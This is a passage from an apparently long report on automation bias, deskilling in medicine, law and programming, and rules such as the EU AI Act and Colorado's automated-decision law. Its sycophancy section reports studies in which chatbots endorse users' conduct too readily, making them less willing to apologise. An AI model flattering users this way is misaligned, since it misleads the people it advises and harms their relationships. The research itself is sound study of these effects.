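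The 14 points are hard to interpret because the trial had no group that worked without AI. They combine the harm that wrong advice did to one group with the help that right advice gave to the other, and the physicians with faulty advice might have scored no better on their own. Errors in half the cases are also far more than a good model makes, and the patients were fictional, so mistakes hurt nobody. Still, many of these physicians accepted bad advice that they were free to ignore, even though they had recently learned to question AI output.

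A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians. They too saw six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which were faulty in three cases. Half the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, and saw a coloured traffic light and a rating from three other AI models beside each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

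Physicians learned no medicine from the cues, although a low rating indicated that a recommendation might be wrong. The improvement suggests that some of the physicians already had the knowledge to do better and needed a prompt to use it. However, if all three models made the same mistake, the traffic light would show green. Physicians might also come to trust the traffic light as readily as they trusted the recommendation.

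### Fabricated citations in court filings

Lawyers have provided the most visible evidence of professionals using AI output without checking it. When a lawyer cites a court decision that a chatbot invented, the lawyer almost certainly never read the decision, because it does not exist. Few other professional errors show so clearly that someone skipped a check.

In the best-known early case, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases at the end of December 2025. By 12 October 2026, when the software vendor Vaquill consulted the database, the total had tripled to 2,184, with 1,492 of the cases in the United States.

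This count doesn't measure how often lawyers file invented citations. Charlotin includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party relied on fabricated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database omits fake citations that nobody noticed or that the judge never mentioned in a decision. The number of filings prepared with AI is also unknown. If it was 2 million, the database would hold about one case for every thousand filings, and if it was 20 million, about one for every ten thousand.

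The growth is just as hard to interpret, because lawyers may be checking less, but more people are also using AI, and judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Hicks also points out that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They had no professional habit of checking citations to lose, so the database contains less evidence about lawyers than the headline figure suggests. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society excluded them from its analysis for that reason and looked only at American lawyers, but new cases appeared so quickly that its sample was out of date almost immediately.

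Some of these lawyers may have been careless before they used AI. A lawyer in 2015 could copy a citation from another brief without reading the decision, and usually nothing happened because the decision existed. In that case, AI would have exposed existing carelessness as well as encouraging a new kind. Researchers could investigate this by looking up every citation in random samples of filings from before and after 2022. That would measure how often filings cite invented decisions, but it would miss subtler errors, such as citing a real decision that doesn't support the argument.

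Professionals still need to check the output of specialised AI products. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still gave fabricated or false information 17% to 33% of the time. A lawyer who pays for such a tool has some reason to trust it more than a free chatbot, which could make the remaining errors easier to miss.

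### Skills that weaken through disuse

Prolonged automation bias can lead to a loss of skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how each decision to hand a task to AI may be reasonable and efficient, while the lack of practice adds up and erodes the skill. In principle, the simple remedy is for people to practise those tasks again.

The idea that relying on automation erodes professional skill comes largely from aviation. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), research on pilots found that automation left their manual flying skills mostly intact but weakened their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. If other professions follow the same pattern, a test of routine technique could miss most of the damage.

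The main evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. Whether the AI was used depended on the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unaided procedures with those from the three months before the centres introduced the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

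Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 procedures performed without AI. The confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

Other things changed besides the AI, however. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection lasted, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned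 against concluding that AI alone caused the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

The fall was also very uneven. The five female doctors' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall back without any cause, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large declines at the centres that started highest. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

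Even if AI did cause the fall, the reason may be reduced attention rather than "deskilling". Three months is a short time to lose an ability practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. Attention could recover much faster than a lost skill.

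A Norwegian trial gives some support to this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, with size estimated by eye.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
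|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Their rate after the AI was removed was almost the same as at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of attention might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI.

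But the Norwegian trial is too imprecise to rule out a lasting loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That group's first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

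Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring, though doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That evidence is a better reason to run a larger trial than to draw a conclusion about doctors in general.

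### Skills that people never acquire

People learn many skills by working through problems they find difficult. When an assistant supplies the answer, learners skip that work and learn less. This loss may be harder to notice than a decline in an experienced doctor's skill, because a beginner has no earlier performance to compare with.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how relying on AI affects skill in 52 programmers who had never used a particular software library. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz on the library without AI.

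Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, the typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI, so the group without AI had more practice fixing them.

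Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the AI | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
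| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people in the last three rows learned about as much as those without AI, or more. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or more able programmers may have chosen to ask for explanations, so the results don't show that anyone can avoid the loss by asking better questions. The 86% average also comes from only two people, which is far too few to be reliable. The quiz came right after the tasks and covered a library that nobody needed for their job. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with AI agents that do the whole task, since these require even less thought from the user.

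*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online, and shows how much such results depend on design. Participants worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

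Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but those in the AI group could pass by copying answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test of ability before the AI appeared, the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems was not.

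In the repeat experiment, 61% of the participants with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the assistant. Participants again chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints. They were also not professionals, and their pay did not depend on answering correctly, so some may have lost interest once they no longer had the assistant.

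Other experiments have changed the assistant itself. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more help when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. In the high-school mathematics experiment described earlier, a tutor that guided students towards answers partly prevented the loss. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people took answers from the AI less often when they were given feedback on their own thinking. It also notes that such designs can stop people from falling behind those who learn without AI, but have not yet put them ahead.

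### Why nobody knows the effect on a whole profession

The coding and fraction experiments each lasted about an hour or less, while people build professional skills over years. A programmer who scores 50% may later look up what they missed, or may keep relying on the assistant and fall further behind. These experiments can't show which happens. The colonoscopy studies ran for longer, but they followed 19 and 13 doctors who had mostly trained before AI was available. None of these studies followed people who had used AI since they began training.

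Surveys reach many more people. In studies reviewed by *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking, or rated their own lower. But these studies compare people at one moment, so they cannot show that anyone's skill declined. This pattern may arise because people who find a task difficult turn to AI more often. Self-ratings are an especially poor guide. In one set of experiments the paper reviews, ChatGPT users did better on logic problems but overestimated how well they had done.

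A study of a whole profession would also need a comparison group without AI, and such groups are becoming hard to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. These measures are feasible for 52 people, but not for every young lawyer in a country.

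Colonoscopy is unusually easy to study because each procedure yields a result that researchers can count. Most professional work yields no such result. A law firm does not know how many weak arguments its lawyers failed to notice last year, so it could not tell whether the number had risen. A profession's membership also changes over time, especially if employers hire fewer juniors, so average skill could fall even if no individual gets worse.

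### When a loss of unaided skill does harm

AI improves results in these professions, though often by less in everyday use than in trials. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, a study of about 17,600 procedures, reports a rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. The extra adenomas were mostly very small, and the detection rate for advanced ones did not improve. Outside medicine, Shen and Tamkin cite a study of call-centre staff who resolved 15% more problems with AI. In most such studies, the least experienced workers, who also have the most left to learn, gained the most.

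A loss of unaided skill need not hurt patients while the AI is running, because they benefit from what the doctor and the AI find together. Suppose doctors' adenoma detection rate is two percentage points higher than before they used AI when it is on, and six points lower when it is off. A clinic would still find adenomas in more patients overall as long as the AI was on for more than three-quarters of procedures. An outage of one day a year would hardly matter, since the clinic could postpone most of that day's appointments, but a pilot whose automation fails in flight or a doctor in an emergency department cannot postpone the work.

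However, AI's benefit has to be measured against how well people did before it arrived. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before AI was introduced. After its introduction, they found them in 22.4% of procedures without AI and 25.3% of those with it over the same period. If the rate without AI fell because using AI had made doctors less skilled or attentive, AI made up for only about half of the fall it caused. If a change in patients or workload caused the fall, the three-point difference may be a real benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefits in the same way, by comparing doctors using AI with doctors whom it had already made less careful.

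Unusual cases are a more frequent problem than outages because the AI can fail on them while appearing to work normally. Pedersen and colleagues note that dangerous growths can look different in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and that their AI system's training data may not have prepared it to detect them. A doctor who relies on the AI's markings may look less carefully at the patients for whom they are least reliable. Similarly, the aviation research found that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure was one of the abilities pilots lost.

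Losing a skill also matters more when people need it to check the machine's work. Accountants lost little of value when software took over their arithmetic, because the software adds correctly and they use their judgement for other decisions. Programmers can probably forget the exact wording of commands without much harm, too. But companies rely on programmers to catch mistakes in code that AI writes, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in that skill.

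Finished work can contain fewer errors even when people check it less well, if the AI they use is more accurate. If an assistant is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch half of the mistakes, 5% of the finished work is wrong. If a better assistant is wrong in 2% of cases and its users catch only a tenth of the mistakes, 1.8% is wrong. Most patients and clients would be better off with the second assistant, even though its users have almost stopped checking. That could change if the remaining mistakes were much more serious, because a missed tumour and a wrong appointment date count the same in an error rate.

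## Rules for professionals and for employers that use AI

A hospital, law firm or other employer can change how its staff use AI even if the developer doesn't change the model. Rules for professionals and employers address different steps by which a helpful assistant can lead staff to miss an error.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty on AI literacy | Developers and deployers of any AI system | National authorities | Misplaced trust, before the work starts |
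| EU oversight duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | National authorities | Accepting an output without review |
| Colorado and California rules on automated decisions | Employers and other organisations that make decisions about people | Attorney general in Colorado; privacy agency and attorney general in California | Accepting a score about a person without review |
| Professional duties and court sanctions | Lawyers and doctors, and some of their supervisors | Courts, bar authorities and medical boards | Handing over work that nobody has checked |
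| Required manual practice | Airlines and their pilots | Aviation regulators | Loss of skill through disuse |

Only required practice acts on deskilling. The other tools work if the person could find the mistake by looking for it.

### What the EU asks of organisations that use AI

The EU AI Act's broadest duty for deployers concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. The duty has applied since February 2025 and covers even a small firm whose staff use an ordinary chatbot. Organisations originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made this change because, according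 to its recitals, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, organisations need no standard course, certificate or AI officer. The regulator still advises them to keep records of what they do, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. The literacy duty may therefore matter most after an accident, when a court asks what the staff knew.

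A short online course could satisfy this duty, but it would probably do little to reduce automation bias. Many physicians in the Pakistani trial accepted faulty advice even after a much longer course. A course about AI also cannot restore professional skills, because it does not teach medicine or law.

The act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that sort job applicants, evaluate workers, grade students or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output and override or stop them. It explicitly mentions automation bias and requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months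 and tell workers before using it on them. The maximum fines are the same as for developers of general-purpose models.

The 2026 amendments postponed both articles without changing their wording. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the duties for hiring, education and credit now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

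These duties don't apply to systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private clinic could therefore use a colonoscopy system put on the market in early 2028 for years without having to assign a competent person to oversee it. An assistant that drafts contracts or reviews code is usually not high-risk, so only the literacy duty applies.

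### Colorado and California on automated decisions

The closest American equivalents are state rules on automated decisions about people. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new law drops the requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care, and focuses on disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes a similar shift in other states.

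Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. The attorney general adopted detailed rules in November, but they are not yet final. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that, under these rules, if a recruiter sees a candidate's AI score before or during the decision, the state presumes that the score influenced it.

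An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently analysed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has decided against the AI's output also helps. The employer could probably rebut the presumption if a manager interviewed the candidates and read their work samples, but not if the manager simply hired the top name on a ranked list.

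These conditions address the causes of automation bias more directly than a literacy course does, because they concern how much time people have and what else they look at. But employers don't have to meet them. An employer that can't rebut the presumption must give notice that it uses the tool and explain the tool's role to rejected candidates within 30 days. If a candidate asks for a human review, the employer must finish it within 45 days without using AI. A company could meet these requirements and still let its recruiters follow the ranking, so that only candidates who request a review are considered carefully.

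California's rules start on the same day but cover fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A business without such a person must usually let people opt out or appeal to a human, although some hiring tools are exempt if they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. Smaller businesses are mostly exempt too, while Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size.

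Colorado's law appears to exclude tools that only summarise or organise information for a human to review, according to the CHRO Association's *Colorado AI Act Finally Signed Into Law*. This gap matters for automation bias because a recruiter who reads 200 AI summaries instead of 200 applications relies heavily on the machine, and can't tell from a summary that it has left out a candidate's best qualification. Both states' rules also leave out most of the work in the previous section, such as a radiologist reading a scan or a programmer checking code, because it doesn't involve deciding who gets a job or a loan.

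The date when Colorado will start enforcing its law is also unclear. Staney reports that a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that the draft presumption, which remains in the adopted rules, went beyond the statute. Crenshaw also asked for at least a year to comply. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind future enforcement.

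### What federal documents cover

Federal bodies have produced hundreds of documents on AI, but few go into detail about how people in a particular sector should use it. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 of these documents, dating from January 2020 to January 2026. The sample came from the AGORA archive and included bills that never became law. An AI model rated how well each document covered 24 risks and 14 sectors. A document had "good coverage" of a risk if it described specific measures, typically in at least a paragraph. Hung and colleagues compared the results with a survey in which 272 experts had rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5.

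To compare the experts' ratings with the documents' coverage, they converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on a risk that also mention the sector. Experts gave finance the highest rating for fraud and scams, which converts to 1. Only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.8. Finance had the largest overall gap, and finance and healthcare had the two largest when the measure also counted how detailed the documents were. These scores can rank sectors, but they don't measure how much regulation is missing. The method makes most gaps positive, because experts rated nearly every sector as fairly vulnerable and most documents mention only some sectors.

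The table gives the counts for the least covered risks and, for comparison, several others.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
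| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Interactions among AI agents | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Overreliance appears in 12% of the documents and weapons and cyberattacks in 16%, a much smaller difference than in the laws on frontier models. AI pursuing its own goals, a central worry about loss of control, is mentioned less often than overreliance. Catastrophic risks therefore don't always get more attention than diffuse effects. The documents cover risks that spread across the economy least, such as the devaluation of human effort, which includes declining appreciation for human skills.

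However, the number of documents is a rough guide to protection. A failed bill counts as much as a major executive order, and the researchers who set up the rating method had compared AI and human ratings on only six documents. Hung and colleagues also point out that AGORA leaves out most general laws that don't mention AI. These include the malpractice and licensing rules that the United States mainly uses to regulate lawyers and doctors.

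### Duties of lawyers and doctors

Professional regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow in some form, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The advisory opinion says lawyers should understand the limits of the tools they use and review AI output, including citations, before submitting it to a court. It also says managing lawyers should set clear policies and make sure staff are trained.

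How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarises. This is sensible, but it relies on later work resembling the sample. The opinion also sets no schedule for retesting the tool, so a firm could follow the advice and still check less each year.

Courts are more forceful in enforcing the duty to verify. In the 2023 Manhattan case, the judge fined the lawyers $5,000. The judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not improper in itself, but that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Some judges have since required lawyers to disclose AI use or certify that they have checked the AI's output.

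Penalties have also grown. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. She reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had failed to deter others. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite fake cases risk contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a criminal investigation.

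It is hard to tell whether such penalties work, and Charlotin's database cannot show whether they do, for the reasons given earlier. The threat of sanctions gives lawyers a strong reason to check that a case exists, because an opposing lawyer can discover an invented decision in minutes. It does little to make them look for weak arguments or overlooked precedents, since these rarely lead to sanctions.

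Medical regulators also hold the individual responsible. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason for doing so. Following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. Britain's General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI. But boards mainly act on complaints, and a doctor who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 98% of the time will seldom attract one.

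### Whether telling people to check works

Psychologists studied instructions of this kind long before chatbots, often in simulated cockpits where an automated aid sometimes failed. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that people who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid but were just as likely to miss problems it had failed to flag. Having a second person present reduced neither error. A review of the field, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts.

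Personal responsibility seems to help more. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports the approach of courts and medical boards, since a lawyer who signs a brief is similarly accountable. Many employees lack this kind of accountability. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, writes that the industry tracked how fast recruiters decided but never how they decided.

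Letting staff see an AI system fail may also work better than warning them that it can. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some trainees encounter failures of an automated aid and only told others that it could fail. Those who had seen the failures checked the aid more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Employers could therefore plant errors in AI output during training. They could also show cues, like the traffic light in the second physician trial, while staff are making decisions.

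The older experiments used alarms and readings rather than fluent text, so the effects may be larger or smaller with chatbots. Still, together with the Pakistani trial, they suggest that a general instruction to check the output is one of the weaker measures.

### When the overseer has lost the skill

A person can have the time, authority and motivation to check a machine's work and still fail because they can no longer recognise its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system.

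| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital's usual results could look excellent even as its radiologists became less able to correct the AI's mistakes. If an AI system misclassified 20 of every 1,000 scans, the experienced group would get about nine of those right and the inexperienced group four. These figures come from a laboratory, and the groups may have differed in more than skill. Experience is also only partial protection, since even the experienced radiologists followed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

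The EU requires overseers to have "competence" and Colorado requires expertise, and these rules could in principle address this problem. But an employer would probably point to qualifications and years of service, which a person keeps after losing the skill. Neither set of rules requires anyone to measure how many AI errors the overseer finds.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to carry out the oversight required of them. The policies can then make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame to whoever was meant to supervise it. The paper proposes requiring government agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

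### Practice without the machine

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in requiring people to stay skilled at tasks that machines usually do for them. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Later that year it issued a binding rule that airline pilots must train in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand, cope with unreliable airspeed readings and recover from stalls. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply.

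The rule is much stricter about the simulator than about everyday flights. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots actually flew by hand. Manual flying may also be the wrong skill to concentrate on, since the research on pilots found a greater loss in awareness and diagnosis. Pilots therefore have to practise working out what has gone wrong as well as controlling the aircraft.

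None of the EU, Colorado or California rules described above requires staff to practise without AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, used a mathematical model to estimate how much practice would be enough. In their model, skill H runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people hand to AI. Skill changes over time at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The model combines learning and forgetting, and the constants α and β set their respective speeds. People learn only from work they still do themselves, and learning becomes very slow when little skill remains. A small constant, ε, allows them to start again from nothing. In simulations, people required to do 20% of tasks without AI kept 92% more skill than people without that requirement.

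That result depends heavily on how fast people learn compared with how fast they forget. If learning is 20 times as fast as forgetting, the equation implies that someone who does 20% of the work by hand eventually settles at about 80% of full skill, and someone who does 10% settles at about 56%. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores and found that learning was only about three times as fast as forgetting. With those values, someone who does 20% of the work by hand would eventually fall to about 4% of full skill.

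The evidence behind the model is also weak. Park and colleagues based its rate of forgetting in medicine on the Polish colonoscopy study, which may not have measured a loss of skill. The Polish doctors also did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI during the second period, so if AI did cause their detection rate to fall, practice well above 20% did not prevent it. The model justifies testing required practice in a trial, but not writing a 20% requirement into law.

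Practising without AI on real patients can also harm them. If AI raises the share of colonoscopies that find an adenoma by two percentage points, doing a fifth of colonoscopies without it would mean missing adenomas in about four of every 1,000 patients. With the eight-point benefit seen in randomised trials, the figure would be 16. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded procedures, much as pilots use simulators, although they could not learn to steer the camera that way.

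## How chatbots change what people believe, feel and do

People also consult chatbots about quarrels, loneliness, politics and tax returns. They mostly do this at home, where no employer or licensing board sets rules for how they use the answers. Researchers have run experiments on four ways a chatbot could change people's conduct. It can agree with them too readily, replace human company, argue for a political position, or carry out a dishonest task they would hesitate to do themselves.

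### Sycophancy

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This training can make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it. If a user describes an argument with a friend, a sycophantic chatbot tells the user that they behaved reasonably. The user becomes surer that they were right and feels less need to apologise, so the quarrel may last longer.

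Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophantic replies are. Across 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta, AI endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

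They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read one reply, which either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants spent eight turns talking to a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives. The researchers had set the chatbot to be either sycophantic or critical, and the sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows how far the sycophantic replies moved people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones.

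| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people already knew the other person and had their own view of what happened. Even then, sycophantic replies reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 10%. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after critical ones.

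These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise, rather than from sycophantic replies making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues found a neutral option hard to create because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been at fault, and someone who did nothing wrong may have no reason to apologise. The experiments also measured what people intended to do right after one conversation, so they can't show whether the effect lasts or how many people later made up.

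The effect held after the researchers accounted for participants' age, personality, attitudes to AI and other traits. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A law that only requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI would therefore probably do little about sycophancy. A neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce the effect either.

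Participants rated the sycophantic replies better and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. Developers that train their models on ratings, or judge them by how often users return, therefore have a reason to leave sycophancy in place. They can resist this incentive, though. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Cheng and colleagues also tested older models, such as GPT-4o.

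### Emotional reliance

A chatbot is available at any hour, for as long as the user wants to talk. A lonely person may talk to it instead of calling a friend, see friends less often, become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. But heavy users would be lonelier on average even if chatbots had no effect, because lonely people have more reason to use them. Only an experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

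In the largest such experiment, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups.

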